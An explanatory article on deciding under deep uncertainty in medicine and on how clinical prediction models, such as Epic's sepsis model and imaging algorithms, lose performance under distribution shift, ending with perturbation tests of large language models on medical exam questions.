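# Robust decision-making under deep uncertainty and distribution shift in clinical AI

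## What does it mean not to know the probabilities in a medical decision?

Robust decision-making is the study of choices that turn out acceptably under many versions of the facts, not only the one that seems most likely. It is useful in medicine because doctors and patients often have to pick a treatment when nobody can confidently state the chance of illness or cure. It is also useful when hospitals use clinical AI, software that learns from past records or scans to make predictions about new patients, because the new patients may differ from the old ones.

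Deep uncertainty means that the people making a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to outcomes. Distribution shift is a difference between the data an AI model was trained on and the data it is used on. The two overlap, since a shift that nobody can foresee is a case of deep uncertainty.

### Known odds, estimated odds and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), sorted probabilities into three kinds by where they come from. One kind follows from the structure of the situation, as with a fair die. In medicine, if two parents each carry one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, their child has a one in four chance of the disease, which can be worked out without a survey.

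Other probabilities come from counting past cases, as in Knight's example of fire insurance. A doctor might use the share of similar patients who had a heart attack within ten years. This figure has a margin of error, which shrinks as more records are collected. Whether the margin matters depends on the decision. Doctors commonly consider a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) once ten-year heart risk passes 10%, and *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* points out that an interval from 30% to 95% is then harmless, because every value in it leads to the same prescription. An interval from 5% to 30% is narrower but much more troublesome, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

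Knight's last kind is the estimate, which people make when a case is too unusual to group soundly with others and count. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, which economists still call Knightian uncertainty. He also thought the difference was one of degree, with cases ranging continuously from a uniform group of insured lives to a wholly unique judgment.

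The newer term, deep uncertainty, is broader. The policy research organisation RAND, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, applies it where experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, on the probabilities, or on how to value the results. The economist Charles Manski has done much to develop the idea in medicine. He is concerned with evidence and knowledge that "do not suffice to yield precise probabilistic predictions", a phrase that Northwestern University's *Applying the tools of economics to medical decision making* (2019) quotes from his book. Manski's *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty* (2018) gives the example of a patient who asks for her chance of developing a disease, when the honest answer may be "20 to 40 percent".

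Sometimes not knowing a probability means that defensible models disagree about it. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) used 3.8 million English patient records to rebuild QRISK, the calculator behind many statin prescriptions. They then made a series of defensible changes, adding risk factors, the calendar year and the region, and filling in missing values differently. Among women whose risk was 9 to 10% in the first version, the middle 95% of risks from the last version ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%. Yet the versions scored almost the same on the usual performance measures. They extrapolated that the choice of version could change whether some 3.8 million people in the UK qualify for a statin.

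Breast cancer calculators disagree in the same way. *Variability Among Breast Cancer Risk Classification Models* compared three of them on 31,115 women, using a five-year risk of 1.67% as the cut-off for high risk. More than a fifth of the women were at high risk according to one calculator and at average risk according to another, and 46.6% were at high risk according to at least one. *Clinical concordance between the Gail and Tyrer–Cuzick breast cancer risk models* found that one calculator flagged 5.9 times as many women as the other in a Turkish group. The recommended calculator can also change. NEJM Clinician reports that the 2026 American cholesterol guideline replaced the older heart-risk equations with a calculator named PREVENT, so a patient's estimated risk can change even if the patient's health and other characteristics stay the same.

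Bayesian decision theorists do not accept that deep uncertainty is a separate condition, because they hold that a person can put a subjective probability on each possibility and choose the action with the best average outcome. Knight partly agreed, conceding that someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the chances were even. Manski replies that a subjective distribution is a form of knowledge, which the doctor may not have, and that a badly chosen one can do damage. His reply seems right, at least where the probability decides the treatment. If two careful doctors read the same file and estimate the probability at 22% and 38%, and those estimates would lead to opposite treatments, averaging them adds no information about the patient.

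### The parts of a decision

Manski's standing example is a patient who may fall ill and a doctor who must choose between surveillance, meaning regular check-ups, and aggressive treatment. For a woman at risk of breast cancer, aggressive treatment could be more frequent scans, a preventive drug or surgery. Surveillance and treatment are the *actions*. The *outcomes* are that she falls ill or stays well. A *state of nature* is one complete way the unknown facts might be, which here means one possible value of her risk. *Utilities* are numbers for how good each combination of action and outcome is for her. These ones are invented:

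| | Stays well | Falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 100 | 50 |
| Aggressive treatment | 93 | 63 |

Treatment lowers a well patient's score by 7 points because of side effects and raises an ill patient's by 13. If we assume that it makes the illness milder without changing its probability, and her risk of illness is *p*, the average score is 100 − 50*p* with surveillance and 93 − 30*p* with treatment. The two are equal when *p* is 35%, so treatment is better above that threshold and surveillance is better below it. Manski's general formula gives the same threshold by dividing the loss to a well patient by the sum of that loss and the gain to an ill one, or 7 / (7 + 13).

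A doctor who knows the risk can now choose the option with the higher score. If the doctor knows only that the risk is between 20 and 40%, the calculation doesn't settle the choice, because surveillance scores higher at 20% (90 points against 87) and treatment scores higher at 40% (81 against 80). A range of 10 to 30% is just as wide but would cause no difficulty, because surveillance scores higher throughout it.

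More data often would not supply the missing probability, and Manski's work on risk calculators shows why. Suppose a calculator gives a patient a risk of one in three, because 200 of every 600 similar patients fall ill. The doctor notices something about the patient that the calculator ignores, such as the age at which a relative fell ill, and knows that 500 of the 600 share this feature. If all 100 patients without the feature fall ill, then so do 100 of the 500 with it, and the patient's risk is 20%. If none of the 100 fall ill, then 200 of the 500 do, and the risk is 40%. Six million records of the same kind would leave the range at 20% to 40%, because they would not show which of the sick patients had the feature.

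### How a clinical model works, and how its patients can change

Many of the risk figures doctors see now come from trained models. Developers start with past records that pair each patient's features (age, blood pressure, laboratory results) with the patient's outcome. The model predicts a risk from the features, and a formula called the loss measures how far each prediction was from the actual outcome. In average-loss training, also called empirical risk minimisation, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average loss across all the records as small as it can.

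In use, the model takes a new patient's features and returns a score, and staff get an alert if the score is above a threshold the hospital has picked. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American records-software company Epic Systems. Sepsis is organ damage from the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the software gives every emergency and ward patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version.

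A low average loss on old records is good evidence about new patients only if the new patients resemble the old. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, set out the standard ways in which they may not:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of patients changes, while the link between their features and the outcome stays the same. A model that learned from younger adults moves to a clinic full of older ones.
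- **Prevalence shift** (many papers say "label shift"): the disease becomes more or less common, while its signs stay the same. Two hospitals see the same symptoms at different rates.
- **Concept shift:** the link between features and outcome changes. After a revision of the treatment protocol, patients with the same test results fare differently from before.

Some real changes fit none of the three types of shift neatly. For example, different scanners can produce different images of the same disease. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-scan model that performed worse on other makes of scanner, and another that learned from healthy eyes and then mistook a lesion for a normal layer of the eye. The official definition of a disease can also change, as it did when sepsis came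 to be defined by signs of organ failure instead of signs of inflammation. Butler and colleagues consider mixed shifts more common than pure ones in healthcare, and warn that statistics alone may not reveal the cause of a shift. In their invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and investigators give more weight to the training records that resemble the new patients. This barely helps, because the second hospital's monitors measure differently.

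A hospital that knows its own sepsis rate, and is confident that nothing else differs, can easily correct for the shift with arithmetic. Shifts are harder to handle at a hospital or in a year from which nobody has data yet. Wong and colleagues studied four American health systems, where 2.2%, 3.7%, 5.9% and 7.1% of patient visits involved sepsis. An analyst could fit a curve to those four numbers and use it to estimate odds for a fifth system, but the four are not a random sample from a stable population of hospitals, and the curve would not account for monitors, coding habits or local treatment. Butler and colleagues reflect this in their notation by giving each hospital or period a label, such as 1 for before COVID-19 and 2 for after, and deliberately putting no probability distribution on the labels.

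Knight had recognized a century earlier that past proportions alone cannot justify confidence that they will hold in future, which takes a further judgment. In the heart-risk records, for example, Pate and colleagues found that the rate of heart disease among otherwise similar patients fell by about 4% with each calendar year, or roughly a third over a decade. This trend altered individual risks more than any other change did. The records run only to the end of 2015, so they cannot show whether the decline continued.

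### Measuring performance

Four measures recur in this field, and they react differently to shift.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how patients are ranked, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged while making accurate risks badly wrong. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk fall ill. Both measures describe groups, so Pate and colleagues' versions of QRISK could score alike and still give the same woman different risks. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes the same problem in medical AI classifiers.

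Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Net benefit is the number of true positives per patient minus the number of false positives per patient, with false positives weighted by their relative harm. The weight comes from utilities like those in the table above, where the harm of treating a well patient is 7/13 of the benefit of treating an ill one. For a sepsis alert that only sends a nurse to the bedside, the weight should be smaller, perhaps one-fifth.

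Suppose an alert has 60% sensitivity (it flags 60% of patients with sepsis) and 90% specificity (it doesn't fire for 90% of those without). The sepsis rates below are the highest and lowest from Wong and colleagues' four systems, and the other figures follow from these rates and the alert's sensitivity and specificity.

| Per 10,000 patients | 7.1% have sepsis | 2.2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 710 | 220 |
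| Correct alerts | 426 | 132 |
| False alerts | 929 | 978 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 12% |
| Correct alerts minus one-fifth of false alerts | +240 | −64 |

Dividing the last row by 10,000 gives the net benefit per patient, which is 0.024 in one hospital and −0.006 in the other. The same alert is therefore better than no alert in the first hospital but worse in the second. Its AUROC is identical in both because AUROC compares sick patients with well ones regardless of how many there are of each. This is a good reason to follow the advice in *Transforming sepsis management* to look at sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold staff will use.

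The example changes only the prevalence, but the real hospital systems also differed in specificity. At 60% sensitivity, Wong and colleagues measured a specificity of 88% at the first and 96% at the second, which brought the predictive values much closer together, to 26% and 20%. Correcting only for the sepsis rate would have given the wrong predictive value for the second.

### What "robust" can mean

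People use "robust" in at least three senses, and these can conflict, as they do for the patient with a 20 to 40% risk. In one sense, an action is robust if its worst case is good. Treatment and surveillance both do worst if her risk is 40%, when treatment is worth 81 points and surveillance 80, so treatment is the robust choice by this standard.

Robustness can mean having a small maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an action does in a given state of nature than the best action for that state. The maximum regret is 1 point for surveillance (at 40%) and 3 points for treatment (at 20%), so surveillance is the robust choice by this criterion.

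It can also mean meeting a minimum standard in most plausible cases, and then the better option depends on the minimum chosen. If the minimum is 81 points, treatment meets it over the whole range of risks, but surveillance meets it only up to a risk of 38%. If the minimum is 84, surveillance is the better option because it meets the minimum up to a risk of 32%, and treatment only up to 30%.

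## How much do clinical prediction models lose when the setting changes?

Researchers usually measure this loss by external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a place or period that its developers did not use to build it. Some models perform as well as before, while others do little better than guessing.

When the setting changes, a model's AUROC can fall, or it can hold steady while calibration worsens and the alert threshold is no longer suitable. A hospital can often fix poor calibration by rescaling the predicted risks, and a poor threshold by choosing a new one, but neither step improves how well the model ranks patients by risk, which is what AUROC measures.

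### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, with one set of weights for every hospital, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. A University of Michigan team tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and measured an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

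The change of hospital does not explain all of that gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official American ones and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh thought Epic's analysis measured something less useful, though he did not think it was wrong.

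Version 2 came out in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital can fine-tune it by adjusting the model's internal numbers using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 visits at four American health systems, starting when each system switched it on. All four had fine-tuned it first. The visits came from one large referral hospital each at Michigan and Oregon, six academic and community hospitals at Emory, and a MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland that serves many poorer patients.

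The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient had a suspected infection (a body-fluid culture plus at least two doses of antibiotics) and worsening organ function. They ignored scores after onset. To compare the sites fairly, they found the score threshold at each site that would have caught 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
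| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version at three sites of its own, so on average the model did about as well as advertised. But the row of scores shows that no single alert threshold would suit all four systems. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory. In Michigan, only 60% of sepsis patients reach a score of even 14 before they fall ill, so fewer would reach 37, and probably far fewer. If all four systems used 14, Michigan would catch 60% of its cases, but the other three would be using less than half the threshold they need to catch 60%, and would get more false alerts along with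 the extra cases. A threshold of 29 would suit Oregon but still miss too many patients in Michigan.

Part of the reason is that the score does not correspond to a fixed probability. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so a score of 29 is calculated differently in Portland than in Atlanta. Giving each hospital its own threshold could equalize sensitivity across all four, but staff in Michigan would still see nearly seven false alerts for every correct one, compared with about three in Oregon.

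Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites. Version 2 did better at every site, and its range was about half as wide. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning, because no site ran version 2 without it.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model caught 62% of cases, and 14.5% of its alerts were correct. These results suggest that the untuned model's performance does not collapse in a new setting, though one health system is limited evidence.

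The Tufts study raises a greater concern about how researchers measure performance. The AUROC of 0.86 uses only the highest score from each stay. For patients with sepsis, only scores from the eight hours before onset count, so earlier false alarms are ignored. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues then repeated the test hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. When they also silenced the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, it fell to 0.53. That drop is larger than any between the four systems in the table, even though the hospital stayed the same. However, hour-by-hour results depend on the chosen time windows, and Wong and colleagues' version, with a 12-hour window, gave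 AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85.

### How common are large losses?

Some models perform well in new settings. Duke University trained its sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, on its own hospital's records from 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on 205,005 emergency visits at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, during 2020 and 2021. Despite the distance, the five-year gap and the pandemic, its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four emergency departments, compared with 0.882 and 0.943 in Duke's own tests.

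A single threshold can sometimes work at several sites, too. Valan and colleagues found that, at a cut-off of 0.8, the model caught between 71% and 78% of cases at every department. Positive predictive value varied more, from 14% to 21%, and was lowest at the department where only 1% of visits involved sepsis. But much stayed the same in this test, because the researchers kept an established definition of sepsis, looked only at the first 36 hours of emergency visits, and used four departments in one organisation. Epic's model, by contrast, was used in intensive care and for stays lasting weeks.

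*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. Nearly all the studies tested first-generation models.

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Average in outside tests | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
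| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Death within months or a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The deterioration tool's average almost equals Epic's figure, but a hospital that relied on the average could have seen anything from 0.63 to 0.85. Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. The studies differed partly in the patients they chose. The 0.63 comes from 500 people with COVID-19, and the 0.51 for readmission comes from 467 people receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital.

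The sensitivity of a fixed threshold also varied between populations. At a score of 45, the end-of-life tool identified 63% of the patients who later died in a group with metastatic cancer, but 23% in a general population aged 65 and over. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the findings mostly concern older models and that the current sepsis model includes local tuning to address this variation. That is a fair point about sepsis, where version 2 has done clearly better, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still running version 1 in August 2025.

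Imaging models, too, typically lose a modest amount of performance, though a minority lose much more. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms that read medical scans. Over 80% did worse on external data, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, and 24% did substantially worse, which *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* explains as a drop of more than 10%. A separate review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, compared internal and external results in 77 studies and found an average drop of 6%, with individual results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

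Both reviews cover older systems and can include only models that somebody chose to test and publish. Yu and colleagues also warn against taking the few improvements at face value, because outside test sets are often small or unrepresentative and sometimes overlap with the training data.

Newer work on other diseases shows the same wide spread. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports that models for diagnosing lupus, an autoimmune disease, had an average sensitivity of 92% in studies that tested only on their own data and 90% in studies with outside data. But sensitivity in a further outside study would probably fall somewhere between 32% and 99%. That range should matter more to a hospital about to install such a model than the two-point difference in averages.

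### Outcome definition

Changing the definition of a disease can change a model's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, using version 2 of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They trained the model on about 250,000 local visits from early 2023, then ran it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores.

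They scored the same predictions against three official definitions:

| Definition of sepsis | Visits that qualify | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's rule for judging hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3, common in research and used to train the model | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| The federal disease agency's definition for counting cases | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The model, hospitals and patients are the same in every row, yet the top and bottom rows differ by 0.09, nearly as much as the 0.10 between the best and worst results among Wong and colleagues' four health systems. The figure in the first row may be high because Medicare's rule requires signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, and the model's inputs include vital signs.

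The definition of sepsis also changes how many alerts count as correct, and the definitions rank differently on this measure than on AUROC. Alerts were correct most often under Sepsis-3 at every threshold, partly because more patients meet that definition. A hospital that switches definitions will therefore change both its AUROC and its positive predictive value, and the two may move in opposite directions, even though its nurses receive the same alerts. The fall in AUROC from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 is therefore a poor measure of how much performance version 1 lost by moving to Michigan.

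### Treatment practice

Clinical records show what doctors did as well as how patients were, so a model can score well by detecting that a doctor is already worried. Version 1's inputs included antibiotics, which predict sepsis because doctors prescribe them when they suspect an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite earlier work in which version 1's AUROC was 0.62 before sepsis set in and fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, once the researchers removed all scores from after treatment began. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion rather than the physiology of sepsis.

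A model that relies on doctors' test orders mainly loses some of its ability to rank patients by risk, and the loss would vary with local habits. Test orders give the model more to work with at a hospital where doctors order tests at the first hint of trouble than at one where they wait.

Version 2 depends much less on this. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no fall in AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first lactate test as the cutoff, so some dependence may remain.

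Treatment can also affect which patients count as having sepsis. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so if an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient may be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made version 2 look more accurate than it was, since clinicians at their sites were seeing its alerts. They found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. Nobody at Mass General Brigham saw the scores, so this could not happen there.

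### Patient mix

AUROC depends on how much patients differ from one another. It is easier to distinguish a patient with sepsis from someone with a sprained ankle than from someone just as ill with another condition. A model can therefore have a lower AUROC in a sicker population even if the relationship between the features and sepsis is the same.

This effect was strong at Mass General Brigham, where about two-thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In a separate test of predicting sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Performance differed by only 0.02 in AUROC among the group's academic, community and small rural hospitals, so it varied less by type of hospital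 than by where in the hospital patients were treated.

The same effect probably explains some of the variation in AUROC among Wong and colleagues' four systems. At Emory and MetroHealth, which had the highest AUROCs, the median visit lasted at most about five hours, compared with about 22 hours in Michigan and 30 in Oregon. An earlier study of version 1 at nine hospitals is also consistent with this. In the figures that Patel and colleagues obtained from its researchers, AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the one where 4% did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

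A model that works well in one department can face concept shift, a change in how variables relate to the outcome, in another department of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared departments within a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the recorded variables were statistically linked to sepsis. In intensive care only 37.7% were, though smaller numbers of patients can also make a link harder to detect. Lactate was the only variable linked to sepsis in all nine departments.

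Differences in patient mix affect alerts at a fixed threshold even more visibly than they affect how well a model ranks patients by risk. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and gave false alarms for fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. In patients over 69, it caught 67% of cases and gave false alarms for 32% of those without sepsis. The same software with the same settings would therefore perform very differently at a hospital that serves a retirement community than at one beside a university.

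### Equipment and shortcuts in imaging

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how scanner changes affect models, using 5,478 prostate MRI studies from 13 European centres. When researchers trained models to estimate how aggressive a cancer was on scans from one manufacturer or protocol and tested them on scans from another, AUROC fell by 0.05 on average, a real but fairly small loss in the models' ability to rank cases.

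Shortcut learning can do much more harm. Average-loss training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data, including patterns that have nothing to do with disease. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, describes the best-known case, a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied. The detector did well in internal tests, but it had learned features of the hospitals themselves, and its performance varied greatly between hospitals.

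An invented example shows how well a model can score by using a shortcut. Suppose developers pool 1,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 2% do. Hospital A's machine prints a small mark in the corner of each X-ray, and the model predicts pneumonia only from that mark. Of the 320 patients with pneumonia, 300 have the mark. Of the 1,680 patients without pneumonia, 700 have it. If we pick one patient from each group at random, only the patient with pneumonia has the mark 55% of the time, and the two are tied another 43% of the time because both or neither have it. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.76.

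So a model that detects no signs of pneumonia gets a respectable score. It will score just as well on pooled X-rays set aside for testing, because the mark works there too. At a third hospital, where everyone has the mark or nobody does, its AUROC is 0.5. Changing the threshold can't help, because the model has no information to rank the patients by. Real models usually combine shortcuts with genuine signs of disease, so their AUROC falls only part of the way to 0.5.

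Results for Parkinson's disease suggest that the type of data affects how much performance a model loses in a new setting. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* reports that one brain-scan model kept its accuracy at an outside hospital (96.4% before and 98.2% after). A voice model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 in recordings from other groups. Another model's balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when it was tested on a language left out of its training.

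A model can also lose only a little of its ability to rank cases in a new setting, yet make far more errors at a fixed cut-off. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* describes software that searches for lesions in images from a swallowed camera. On external images, its AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.922, which is still excellent by most standards. But at the developers' fixed cut-off of 0.5, the share of normal images it wrongly flagged rose 18-fold, from 1.3% to 24%.

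### Recording practice and change over time

A model can use only the data the hospital has entered by the time it makes a prediction. Epic advises against using version 2's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude patients who became septic within that hour and had no blood count. Because hospitals differ in how fast they draw and process blood, this removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. The 60% sensitivity in their results leaves these patients out. With them included, the model warns of about 54% of cases at Emory and 42% in Michigan.

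Recording practice also changes within a hospital. Kopanitsa followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody altered the models, their thresholds or their purpose during that time. Kopanitsa tracked AUROC and the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out as much as they should be. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overstated relative to low ones. Each entry below gives the value before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that.

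| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Harm within 30 days, predicted from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first three systems, calibration went wrong well before ranking did. The sepsis model also came to overestimate risk, and by the later period a prediction of 50% corresponded to a real risk of about 40%. A doctor using it to compare two patients would still usually have picked the sicker one, but a rule such as "call the team above 50%" would have triggered calls for patients whose real risk was below 50%. The scan-based system was the exception, as its ranking worsened more than that of the others.

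Kopanitsa then looked for what had changed alongside calibration. Patients' age and sex had almost no connection with it. In the ward system, missing inputs had the strongest connection, followed by late data and changes in which inputs were available. In the sepsis system, missing inputs also had the strongest connection, followed by changes in which inputs were available. The missing data were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. These are correlations from four anonymous systems in one organisation, so they do not prove that missing or late data made the predictions worse. But they suggest that a model could lose calibration because of a new form or a slower laboratory, even if the hospital's patients, doctors and scanners stayed the same.

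Dutta and colleagues detected no drift in version 2 at Mass General Brigham over five and a half months, but they tracked AUROC and a related measure of precision weekly and did not track calibration over time. A weekly chart of AUROC would also have looked nearly flat for three of Kopanitsa's four systems, which lost only 0.01 of AUROC in their first six months while their calibration slopes fell by 0.09 to 0.13.

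## Do large language models hold up better when conditions change?

A conventional model such as Epic's sepsis tool learns from a known set of hospital records, so researchers can check how new patients differ from those in the records. That is much harder with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, including medical textbooks, journals and exam questions, and few of them publish that text. If a chatbot solves a case of a rare disease, outsiders usually can't tell whether its training text contained nearly the same case.

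Users also change the model's behaviour after training by giving it instructions, documents or access to other software. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specification* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes it harder to separate development from use. It also warns against treating consistent results on several test sets as proof of robustness, since the relationship between the test sets is generally unknown.

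Researchers therefore alter the conditions of use and check whether the answers get worse. They reword the question, change the answer options, add or remove details, choose harder cases, switch language, or have members of the public write the prompts.

### Changing the question

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice medical test, and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. The patient's story stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the right treatment should have rejected all the other options.

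All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues took this as a sign that the models rely more on familiar patterns than on reasoning. That may well explain Llama's fall, but the altered questions are also harder, because ruling out every listed answer takes more work than recognising a good one. No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how many points a person would lose. The two models that lost the fewest points were the two built to reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

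Patients don't give a model a list of possible answers. In *Green Shielding* (2026), hiding the options reduced accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA and by 3.9% on another exam set, MedXpertQA. Some loss is expected, since a list of options helps anyone, but it means a multiple-choice score overstates how well a model answers open questions. Models also often changed their answer when the user asked whether a different one was correct. Adding an anxious sentence or telling the case in the first person made less difference.

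Large language models seem to lose little accuracy when prompts use everyday wording. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) compared two kinds of change on small models. Replacing professional terms with lay ones lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the open-source models and did not lower it for GPT-4.1 Nano. Adding false details lowered accuracy by 6.8 and 8.0 points, respectively. This is roughly what we should expect from broad training. The training text often pairs "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", but a large vocabulary doesn't help when a false detail changes the evidence itself.

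Larger models vary in how well they handle contradictory details. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) measured how often a contradiction made a model abandon a correct judgment. The rate was 27% for GPT-5, 15% for Qwen3-Max, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for DeepSeek. All four models reversed only about 5% of their judgments about which problem was most urgent.

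Typing errors still reduce the accuracy of at least one 2026 model. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tested general rather than medical tasks, found that simulated keyboard errors cut the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in its "Thinking" mode by about 15 points, the largest drop of any leading model tested. Longer reasoning seems to have protected models in the exam experiment, but here it made the drop in accuracy larger.

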